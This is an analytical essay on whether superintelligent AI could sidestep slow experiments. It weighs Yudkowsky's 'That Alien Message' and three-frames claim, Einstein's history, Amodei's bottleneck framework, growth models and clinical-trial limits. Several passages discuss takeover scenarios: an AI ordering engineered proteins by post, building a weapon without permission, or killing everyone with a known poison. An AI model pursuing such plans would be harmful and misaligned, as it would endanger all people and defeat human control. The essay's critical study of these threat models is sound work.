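Yudkowsky thinks people waste almost all the information in their observations, so a superintelligence could manage with far fewer new observations than people need. Chollet disagrees, and thinks clever people already learn nearly as much from their observations as anyone could. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But they argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that the wait would be much shorter than human experience suggests, because a good enough thinker can often find a way around a slow test.

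### How much an observation can tell

In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the average person has an IQ of 140 and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After five hours people notice that the pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 signals and guess it is a kind of picture. The signals stop after about seven weeks, when 4,194,304 have arrived, and another picture comes ten years later. By comparing the pictures, physicists gradually work out the laws of a universe with five dimensions.

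They come to believe that their world is a simulation running on a computer in that universe, whose inhabitants are rather dim and think extremely slowly. Humanity breaks into the aliens' computer network, solves their equivalent of protein chemistry, and pays one of them to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The vials contain tiny machines, which build better ones. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity. The story retells the mail-order protein scenario from the machine's point of view, with humanity in the machine's role.

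Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. (He also claims that a superintelligence would think of general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple, which critics have disputed at length.) The story can't be evidence for this, since its author decided that the physicists would succeed and that the tiny machines would work. Even in the story, the physicists have to make major changes to their theory after the third picture. They also read the aliens' scientific papers, so they benefit from experiments that others did.

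The argument behind the story is easier to judge if we measure evidence in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the possibilities, so 20 of them can pick out one of

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

equally likely hypotheses. Yudkowsky notes in another essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, that 100 million hypotheses need only about 27 bits. Even picking one protein from all the possible chains of 100 amino acids takes only about 432. A minute of high-definition video contains hundreds of millions of bits, so it can seem as though a shortage of data should hardly ever be a problem.

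Most of those bits, however, have nothing to do with the question. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, so it takes about 20 bits to identify one. A day of film of an empty car park contains none of those bits, however cleverly anyone studies it, while two seconds of film of the owner's thumb entering the PIN may contain all 20. Yudkowsky grants this, writing that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity conveys nothing about it and that repetition adds nothing either.

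He puts more weight on faint correlations. Suppose a clue about the PIN points the right way 51 per cent of the time. It carries about 0.0003 bits, so in principle about 70,000 independent clues like it could identify the number. No person could combine so many clues, but a machine might. It would still have to learn which way each clue pointed. Sometimes there are no clues to combine, as with the two explanations of the shrinking tumour, which fit every published measurement equally well.

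### Ways round a slow test

Yudkowsky and Soares list several things that a fast thinker could do instead of waiting. The simplest is to work out the answer from what one already knows. Someone who can't remember locking the front door, for example, could go home and try the handle, or could infer that they locked it because they remember putting down the shopping to look for the key. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of some AI systems that now learn to control robots purely in simulation. This works because physicists have known the laws that govern a moving robot leg for centuries, but nobody can simulate a whole human cell nearly as well.

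Sometimes a quicker test can replace a slow one. Paint manufacturers who want to know how a coating will look after ten years outdoors put it in a chamber with damp air and strong ultraviolet light, which ages it in months. They trust the chamber because people have compared its results with paint that spent years outdoors, so somebody had to do the slow test at least once.

Quick tests are often unreliable, but a laboratory can run many of them at once. If a test is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If a drug harms people but not mice, testing it on more mice won't reveal the harm.

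A thinker can also combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards. Suppose one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated. A laboratory could test them one by one, or it could give each sample a different ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools. The first pool gets a little of every sample whose number has a 1 in the first place, the second pool gets a little of every sample with a 1 in the second place, and so on. The pools that test positive show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1s, and so identify the sample. Ten tests, all run at once, replace up to a thousand, and each supplies one bit of information. The method fails if two samples are contaminated or if mixing dilutes the contamination too much. Otherwise it replaces laboratory work with reasoning, which would suit a machine that needs few resources to think.

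Better equipment can help too. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could order one bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs separately. They also imagine a bacterium that takes instructions by radio. Either might save a lot of time once it worked, but developing it would be its own research project, probably with many failures.

Sometimes one plan will work whatever the truth turns out to be. A chef who knows that a guest is allergic to one of ten ingredients can leave out all ten. No single plan works when the precautions conflict, as when a patient has one of two diseases and the treatment for each makes the other worse.

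Remembering the key or leaving out the ten ingredients removes the need for a test, while the other methods only make testing faster or cheaper.

### Genomes, space probes and satellites

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project, which read the sequence of human DNA, as an example of people finding bottlenecks and removing them. The totals they give are right. According to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), an announcement from NHGRI, the American institute that helped lead the work, Congress heard at the outset that the project would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, but whether that is right depends on what counts as mapped. A draft from June 2000 already covered 90 per cent of the part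 that contains genes, but it had about 150,000 gaps, and only 28 per cent of it was finished.

Much of the acceleration came from automated sequencing machines that reached laboratories in the late 1990s. Engineers had to build and test those machines, so the project is an example of better experiments rather than fewer. It was also unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories could read different stretches of DNA at the same time, but it still took about 13 years instead of 15. NHGRI reported that fewer than 400 gaps remained in 2003, in regions that the technology of the time could not read reliably. Researchers had closed nearly all of them by 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces. Thinking harder in 2003 would not have filled the gaps, because no existing measurements determined the missing letters.

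The comparison between software and space probes, which can't be brought back for repairs, gives Yudkowsky and Soares better support. When NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars in 2012, a hovering rocket platform lowered it to the ground on cables. Engineers could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where the gravity and air are different, yet it worked the first time. They had tested the parachute in a wind tunnel and the radar on aircraft, and they had data from earlier landings. By reasoning from these separate results, they could reliably predict the outcome of something nobody had tried. But NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. A trial flight would have exposed the mistake, but so would a more careful reading of the code, so a superintelligence might well have avoided it.

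Yudkowsky and Soares use GPS satellites as an example of how engineers can build for two theories at once. Einstein's work implies that a satellite's clock gains about 445 trillionths of a second every second on a clock on the ground, which would soon ruin the system's accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers programmed the satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The historian David Kaiser gives a different account in *Secret Clocks* (2026). He writes that the programme's first satellite, launched in June 1977, had a switch that let controllers on the ground apply or remove the predicted correction. They left the correction off at first, for about 20 days according to the physicist Neil Ashby's *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*. The clock gained 442.5 trillionths of a second every second, within 0.56 per cent of the prediction, and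 the controllers then turned the correction on. Engineers built the correction into later satellites before launch.

The switch meant that the satellite would have been useful even if the effect had failed to appear, but the engineers still did the experiment in orbit. The switch also covered only two possibilities, the predicted correction and none. Ashby writes that people were unsure even of the sign of the effect, and if the clock had run slow, neither setting would have been right. Knowing the theory also didn't protect the system from ordinary faults. Kaiser reports that in 1985 a physicist had to send out replacement chips because a bug had stopped some receivers from applying the correction.

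Yudkowsky and Soares say that a civilisation with space flight could have tested Einstein's theory this way in less than a day. The numbers support them, since the satellite's clock gained about 38 millionths of a second a day, which atomic clocks could easily detect. But someone first had to develop atomic clocks and rockets, which in 1915 would have been a much bigger job than photographing an eclipse.

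### Einstein in his armchair

Yudkowsky and Soares's most important example is general relativity, which describes gravity as a curving of space and time. The theory predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight, and British astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this first test on new data took eight years, but that the delay held up no real progress because careful thinkers could already tell from Mercury's orbit that the theory was right. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun gradually moves round, and Newton's theory left about 43 seconds of arc per century of this movement unexplained (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree), which general relativity fully accounts for.

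The eight years are misleading because Einstein completed the theory only in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. For more than half of that period, careful thinkers had no correct theory to believe in. In 1911, Einstein had predicted half the correct amount of bending. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure it in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians arrested the astronomers. Brush (2010) notes in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* that an accurate measurement would have found twice the bending Einstein then expected.

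Brush found that experts considered Mercury stronger evidence than the bending of light, although Yudkowsky and Soares also say that scientists gave Einstein no credit for Mercury because the data were old. Experts gave it more weight because it involved a deeper part of the theory and astronomers had already spent decades failing to explain it in other ways. This helps the argument that old data can settle a question, but the data had not settled it for most people in Britain. Earman and Glymour (1980), in *Relativity and Eclipses*, found no evidence that many British physicists had warmed to the theory before 1919. This was partly because the war had kept German journals out of the country. Some measurements also seemed to count against the theory. The director of an American observatory reported that photographs of the 1918 eclipse ruled out Einstein's figure for the bending of light,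 and many astronomers had looked without success for the slight reddening of sunlight he had predicted.

Earman and Glymour argued that the British astronomers had ignored results that did not fit, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that the eclipse measurement had favoured Einstein essentially by luck. Two other studies support the astronomers. Daniel Kennefick found no sign that bias had distorted the analysis (*Not Only Because of Theory*, 2007), and Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalysed the data and found the original conclusion sound (*The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, 2020).

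*Einstein's Speed* also praises Einstein for reasoning for years from his armchair without making any mistake that needed new experiments to correct it. He did make a serious mistake. In 1912–13 he considered nearly the right equations, rejected them and published wrong ones (Janssen and Renn, 2015, *Arch and scaffold*). In June 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso tested the wrong theory on Mercury's orbit and found that it explained only 18 of the missing 43 arcseconds (Janssen and Renn, 2021, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*). Einstein kept quiet about the result and kept the theory. In the autumn of 1915 he found two flaws in it by rechecking his own reasoning, and within weeks he had the right equations.

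Einstein corrected his theory without a new experiment, so Yudkowsky's claim still stands. The necessary information was available in 1913, and a better reasoner might have found the right theory more than two years sooner. But Einstein grew more confident in the wrong theory during 1914, and anything built on his best judgement that year would have been built on a mistake. An AI can skip the tests only if it can think of the right theory and also tell which of its theories are right.

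### Was Einstein lucky?

In 1919 Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, a student of Einstein's in Berlin, asked him what he would have said if the eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity. By her recollection, he replied that he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky defends this confidence. He argues that Einstein must have had at least 27 bits of evidence, whether or not he knew it, to single out the right theory from 100 million. Einstein is unlikely to have had only just enough evidence to think of the theory, so he probably had enough to be almost sure of it.

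A commenter objected that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein could have just been lucky. Luck could explain part of his success, but not all of it. Suppose that about 17 bits of evidence narrow 100 million theories down to 1,000, and that 1,000 physicists then each choose one of those at random. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will choose the right theory, and historians will write about whoever does. But that physicist had only a one in a thousand chance of being right, and so had no good reason to feel sure.

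Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He warns in *Einstein's Speed* that history remembers whoever got to the truth first, and that attempts at armchair reasoning have often failed. But he argues that Einstein succeeded too many times in a row for it to be chance. This is a good argument, but Einstein's later failures count too. He spent much of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, relying heavily on mathematical elegance, and never found one that worked. Meanwhile, physicists were learning from experiments about two more forces inside the atomic nucleus, which his theories left out.

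## The middle view: what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful

Einstein's last thirty years suggest that even a great intellect can achieve little without the other things it needs. In October 2024 Amodei built a general framework around this idea and introduced the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence." He wanted to know how large those returns would be and how soon they would arrive. The closest economics he knew of was work on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and on the other investments firms need to make before they can profit from them.

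Amodei took a position between two views that he thought false. The first is that a superior intelligence would solve every scientific and practical problem within days. The second is that a shortage of data and various social obstacles limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It could order materials, control laboratory robots and tell human staff what to do. He then asked what would still hold it back.

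### Five limits

The outside world limits how fast research can go. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal studies take months, and a scientist often has to see one result before designing the next test. Data may also be lacking, as in particle physics, an example both Amodei and Kelly use. Amodei doubts that superintelligent researchers would do drastically better there, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. His example is three bodies, such as stars, orbiting one another under gravity, where a tiny measurement error eventually ruins the forecast.

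People also impose limits through laws, habits and fears. Nuclear power and supersonic airliners both worked, but their use stayed limited. Amodei attributes much of this to regulation and misplaced fear, though Concorde's fuel costs also contributed. His last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the chip's design.

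Only the laws of physics are absolute in this account. Amodei expects the other limits to slow AI down heavily at first, but expects it to find ways around many of them later. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. An AI might help build a bigger particle accelerator, or help set up places where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. How much AI could achieve in ten years depends on how long these workarounds take, and he has no general formula for that.

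### Biology in fast forward

Amodei used to be a biologist, and his best-known forecast is about biology. He estimates that biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

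He gives several reasons. The same few researchers often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck (though famous researchers also find it easier to get money and good students). The projects often start small, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. Scientists could often have made them years earlier. Amodei says biologists had known about CRISPR, which bacteria use as an immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

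The history of CRISPR supports him less than that summary does. Japanese biologists noticed strange repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA in 1987, but didn't know what they were for. In 2003 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared the DNA between the repeats with public databases and found that some of it matched viruses. He guessed correctly that the system was a defence, but several journals rejected his paper, which wasn't published until 2005. A superintelligence could perhaps have made the same comparison as soon as the databases held enough viral sequences. But researchers still had to show by experiment that the system protects bacteria, and then find the molecules that cut the DNA, which took until 2011. Better thinking could have saved some of the 25 years, but probably not most of them.

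The tenfold figure also requires the rest of biology to keep up. Suppose that the major discoveries account for half of all progress and start to come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its old pace. Biology as a whole then moves

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5

times as fast. Amodei expects more than this because he thinks that most other progress follows from the major discoveries.

He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years in 5 to 10. Over ten years that would be the same average pace, but the longer period matters because he expects a delay that extra researchers can't shorten. A baker with a thousand ovens can make a thousand loaves in the few hours it takes to make one, but can't have one ready in ten minutes. Similarly, scientists have to build instruments and repeat experiments some minimum number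 of times. To finish in one year, they would need too many things to work at the first attempt. In ten years they could go through several rounds, with a huge number of projects in each.

Clinical trials are an obvious threat to this timetable. Amodei blames much of their length on weak drugs, because a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. The statistics support him. If half of all patients recover without treatment, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that raises recovery to 55 per cent, but only about 20 in each group if the drug raises recovery to 90 per cent. Amodei notes that mRNA vaccines against Covid won approval in 9 months, and he thinks about a year per drug is fast enough for his forecast.

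### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, reached a similar figure for technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They began with the supply of AI labour. They estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. The number of AI systems doing research could therefore grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent.

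Progress doesn't rise in proportion to the number of researchers, because they find the easy ideas first and often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard model from the economics of growth:

Ȧ/A = αS^λ A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its growth rate, S is research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplication and β at 2.4 to allow for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year, which they take as the normal pace. A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate, or 12.5 per cent a year.

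Research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to reach the faster pace at once. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find. Over the decade, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total rise of about 620-fold.

The calculation so far treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories, they assume a weight of 0.7 for thinking and 0.3 for physical work and equipment. If the physical side doesn't grow, thinking has to grow by a factor of 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800, which they round to 10,000.

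In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs bigger, and AI doesn't set off a loop of ever faster self-improvement. Even so, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten million times in a decade. That is a thousand times more than they think a century of progress in that decade would require, and they conclude that such progress is more likely than not.

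The margin is enormous, but it depends on MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that extra thought can always make up for missing experiments. In their formula, a laboratory that never gets another microscope can still speed up without limit as long as its scientists think more. In a footnote, they try a harsher assumption, under which researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and then mostly wait for experiments that must be done one after another. Ten million times as much thought then raises technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, about a 13-fold increase. Even this leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they accept that their case is no longer clear on this model.

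Their century of progress is also an average over all fields. They point out that mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that rely on simulation could produce all of it even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. It might therefore include no new cancer drugs, whereas Amodei's forecast is about medicine.

### Critics on both sides

Some critics think Amodei is much too cautious. They say he gives no reason why AI would stay near the level of his Nobel laureates for a decade, when it could help to build far more capable successors. Those systems could put more thought into getting round a slow experiment than humanity has ever put into any problem, so the critics don't see how he can be confident that there is no way round it. Fast robots, for instance, could replace slow manual work in the laboratory. Amodei's own argument about biology supports their view. If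 a few new tools drive most progress because they overcome complexity and missing data, a machine good at inventing such tools should remove bottlenecks quickly in other fields too.

Amodei answers in a footnote that AI probably will improve itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will limit what the extra intelligence can do. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since the critics argue that extra intelligence could remove those factors. In another footnote he says that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence. That may be a good reason to go no faster, but it doesn't show that AI couldn't go faster. The critics haven't shown that every bottleneck can be overcome, or how long that would take. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes a middle position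 on one limit, training data, arguing that shortages would slow AI's self-improvement but not stop it from accelerating.

Ruxandra Teslo, who trained in genomics and now works on clinical trial policy, makes the opposite criticism. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that regulation, trials and a lack of political will hold medicine back more than a lack of intelligence does. She compares medicine with housing, where people have known for decades how to build better homes, yet homes cost more than ever. Her best medical example is baby KJ, an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. The scientists behind it know how to treat the next child, but they can't easily do it because manufacturing costs too much, partly because of regulation.

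She also points to Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. *Clinic-in-the-Loop* explains that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled roughly every nine years since the 1950s. Over sixty years, that makes drugs about a hundred times as expensive to develop, even though scientists' tools improved enormously. Regulation isn't the only possible reason, since companies had already found many of the easier drugs and a new medicine has to improve on good, cheap old ones. More knowledge can still help, though. Teslo notes that the trend has eased in the past decade, partly because genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work.

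Amodei suggested in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better drugs could cut trials to a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that a better drug is more likely to pass its trial but that the trial may take just as long. Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, has an unusually reliable animal model. Almost 84 per cent of final-stage osteoporosis drug trials succeed, against about 58 per cent for all diseases, yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Few patients break a bone in any given year, so companies typically must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

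A much better drug would make even this trial smaller. Suppose 2 per cent of untreated patients break a bone each year. A one-year trial would need about 14,600 people to detect the effect of a drug that prevents 30 per cent of the fractures, but only about 800 if the drug prevents them all. Amodei is therefore right that strong drugs need far less testing. But the trial still has to run long enough for fractures to occur and for any slow side effects to appear. Teslo adds that AI would need a lot of data from human patients to design such good drugs, and that this data comes from trials.

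According to Axios' *Medical breakthroughs collide with the health system* (2026), Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company Insitro, said that researchers were finding good hypotheses about disease much faster and that clinical development was now the bottleneck.

Teslo expects AI to design better drugs, and Amodei includes human constraints among his five limits, so they disagree mainly about how far intelligence can loosen those constraints. An employee of an AI company told Teslo that AI would soon be extremely persuasive, and that it already beat professional debaters on some tests. But winning a debate may not be enough, because homeowners who oppose a new block of flats often understand the case for it and still don't want it next door.

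Her argument is about benefits, and we can infer much less from it about dangers. Amodei says a well-behaved AI would respect human constraints. An AI trying to make a weapon would not seek permission to run a trial, though it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

### Why the economy has changed so little

By 2026 AI could disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but the American economy still looked fairly ordinary, though not stagnant. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, almost twice as fast as in the second (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1 per cent (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Output per hour of work rose by 2.4 per cent over the year, compared with a long-run average of 2.2 per cent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse's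 century in a decade would mean growth of about 12.5 per cent a year on a related measure of productivity.

Some of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4 per cent in the first estimate for the quarter. This equipment counts towards national investment before anyone uses it. America imports much of it, so Econbrowser considers the net boost to American output smaller than the spending.

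Bottlenecks could explain why the rest of the economy has changed so little. If AI did a tenth of all work, measured by cost, for free, and people still wanted everything in the same proportions, the freed resources would raise total output by only about 11 per cent (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). Spread over ten years, that would add roughly one percentage point to growth each year.

Slow adoption is another explanation. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around them. Amodei told Patel that AI's abilities were growing exponentially and that its spread through the economy was following on a second exponential, also fast but "not infinitely fast". A large company has to satisfy its lawyers, check security and explain the new tool to several layers of managers. (An AI acting on its own would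 not have to wait for any of this.)

Patel thought that people used slow adoption as an excuse for what AI could not yet do. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee can't read all of a company's messages in minutes, as an AI can. If adoption were the only obstacle, AI should be easier to take on than a person. Amodei insisted that the delays were real, but he agreed that nothing like his imagined AI existed yet. A ceiling on intelligence would also fit the figures, because a model that had reached it might be little more useful than the people it worked with.

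Comparisons between and within companies could separate these explanations, which national statistics can't do. A drug company, for example, might replace its AI with a much more capable one and keep the same laboratory, staff and data. If there is a ceiling on intelligence and the old model was close to it, the new model's suggestions will pass their tests no more often than the old one's did. If testing is the bottleneck, more of the suggestions will pass, but untested ones will pile up, and a second laboratory will help more than another model upgrade. If slow adoption is the cause, companies that reorganised early will pull ahead of rivals with the same models and equipment, and the rivals will catch up once they reorganise too. If Patel is right, people will go on outperforming AI at some jobs even where both have the same tools and rules.

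Prices can also reveal a bottleneck, because whatever is scarce becomes more expensive. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, found that computer prices, which had been falling, were rising at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent. He also cites widespread reports of businesses that could not find construction workers. This is good evidence of a shortage of the things companies need to build AI. If physical work limits what AI can do once it is built, the prices of laboratory time and skilled technicians should rise too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent over the year, but this is weak evidence of such a limit, because productivity grew by only 0.1 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, long before AI could have made much difference.

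## How much can be worked out from data already collected

If laboratory tests are a bottleneck, one way around it is to learn more from past tests. Whether that can work depends on what information the existing data contain and whether anyone could extract it in a reasonable time.

Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim about this in *That Alien Message*. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory likelier. He adds that it might guess general relativity from a single frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

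### Three frames of a falling apple

Acceleration takes at least three frames to see. Two frames show how far the apple fell between them, and a third shows whether it then fell further in the same time. At 30 frames a second, the distance grows from one interval to the next by

g × t² = 9.8 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres,

or about 1.1 centimetres. If each pixel covers a millimetre, rounding the apple's three positions to the nearest pixel typically puts this figure out by about 0.7 millimetres, or 6 to 7 per cent. The AI would learn that the apple speeds up, and roughly by how much.

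General relativity's correction to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface is roughly GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This is about 0.7 parts in a billion, so the pixel error is nearly 100 million times too big. Software can locate an edge to much less than a pixel, but the air's buoyancy alone reduces a falling apple's acceleration by about one part in 700, which would still hide the correction. Even a perfect measurement of the acceleration couldn't distinguish the two theories, because Newton's gives the same figure if the Earth is very slightly heavier.

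A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that the film wouldn't even support Newton's theory, in which every mass attracts every other. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. If they weighed 100 grams each and floated half a metre apart in empty space, each would drift just over a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, or roughly the width of ten atoms. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity does. To measure the attraction between objects in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built experiment with two 160-kilogram lead balls, a delicate balance and a closed room.

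The AI could suppose that the apples are falling towards some enormous mass out of shot, but titotal thinks simpler explanations would come first, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is inside an accelerating rocket.

Some readers replied that one could easily imagine a planet outside the frame, and that a picture contains much more than a fall. Shadows, glints and coloured fringes carry information about light, and the theory of light led Einstein to relativity. titotal answered that a webcam records only how much light passes through a red, a green and a blue filter at each point, so most of the detail that physicists learned from is missing. He had also asked readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass and think how an AI might deduce relativity from them, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither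 Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

A longer film would add little, because most of it would repeat what came before. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the physicists learn little from the fourth picture, and the next three look almost exactly as they expect.

### Thinking of a theory and having grounds for it

titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky's words claim only that it would be on the list. This is much easier to believe, because the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the necessary geometry by 1854, six decades before Einstein used it. A mind that knew enough mathematics might write down the equations without seeing an apple at all.

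The example of the accelerating rocket also supports Yudkowsky's argument more than titotal intended. Einstein's first step towards general relativity, in 1907, was to notice that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. An AI that couldn't tell whether its data came from a planet or an accelerating rocket would have found the same clue. However, Einstein already had special relativity, which rested on decades of experiments with electricity and light.

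So the AI might well think of general relativity, but that would be of little use unless it could also pick the theory out from all the other explanations it had thought of. Under Solomonoff induction, the ideal procedure that favours shorter explanations, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's starting weight. If general relativity takes 50 more bits to state than a rule that everything in view accelerates downwards, it starts out 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, times less likely. Three frames that fit both explanations don't change those odds.

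One of titotal's critics doubted that Einstein's theory was so much more complex than Newton's, since the two might look about equally simple to a mind that found curved geometry as natural as flat geometry. titotal accepted that general relativity was the natural choice for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light, but not for someone with only three pictures. Another critic guessed that the laws of physics would fit into a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes, which seems more than enough to identify the laws. But an explanation of the images also has to describe the camera, the apple and the planet, which takes far more space than the laws do. An AI looking for the shortest total description might therefore accept worse physics to get a shorter account of everything else.

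Yudkowsky's claim may be literally true, but it gives the AI nothing to act on. The stronger claim, that three frames would give the AI good reason to believe general relativity, is false. This matters little, since even the critic who defended the simplicity of Einstein's theory declined to defend the claim about three frames. titotal also grants that no real AI would know so little. One with internet access could look up general relativity in an encyclopedia.

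### When the laws are already known

Such an AI would have to work out what the laws imply, for example whether a molecule that nobody has made will stick to another. Computing the answer from basic laws, instead of measuring it, is called first-principles simulation. For nearly all of chemistry the relevant law is the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known since 1926.

The equation is short, but its exact solution soon becomes too big to write down. Electrons repel one another, so a physicist can't solve for each one separately. The solution has to include a number for every possible combination of all their positions. Suppose we divide a small region of space into a coarse grid, with 10 points in each direction and so 1,000 points in all. One electron then needs 1,000 numbers, two need a million, and N electrons need

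1,000ᴺ = 10³ᴺ.

titotal's example is salt, whose basic unit of one sodium and one chlorine atom has 28 electrons. Storing their state would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Since a real crystal of salt behaves correctly without anybody doing the sum, it is often quicker to measure one.

Physicists get round this with approximations. In the most popular, density functional theory, they track only how densely the electrons are packed at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid however many electrons there are. But nobody has a practical exact formula for how the electrons' energy depends on that density, so physicists use approximate ones.

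titotal illustrates the resulting errors with the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can move freely through a material. Metals have no gap, insulators have a wide one, and the gap in an LED sets its colour. The simplest approximation often gives half the true gap or less. A more elaborate method called GW is much more accurate, but in the comparison titotal cites, it was still off by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. Changing the gap by 11 per cent is enough to turn a red LED yellow.

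GW, the better method, also becomes slow much sooner. If the number of electrons rises tenfold, the simple method takes about 1,000 times as long and GW about 10,000 times as long. On titotal's illustrative figures for a 128-core computer, the simple method takes a minute for 100 electrons and two years for 10,000, while GW takes 100 minutes and 19,000 years.

Even a perfect calculation would describe an ideal crystal, but real crystals contain impurities. Adding one boron atom for every 100,000 silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity about a thousand times better. However well an AI understood silicon, someone would still have to measure the impurities in the particular block it used.

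titotal applied this reasoning to Yudkowsky's mail-order plan and put the chance that at least one step is beyond practical calculation above 99 per cent. That figure is for a plan that must work with almost no testing, and it includes modelling human bodies well enough to be sure of killing everyone. Critics pointed out that an AI could avoid that step by using a poison already known to be deadly. It might also accept a few rounds of failure. The estimate is therefore a reasonable objection to the version of the story in which everything works the first time, but it isn't an estimate of how likely an AI is to succeed in the end.

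### Better approximations and easier problems

Other critics doubted that today's approximations are close to the best possible. One asked whether physicists who came back to diamond after a century would still be using the GW approximation. titotal answered that mathematics must set some limit on the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, and that a person who hasn't studied quantum chemistry has no basis for confidence about where that limit lies. That is fair, but pessimists who haven't studied it have no basis for confidence either.

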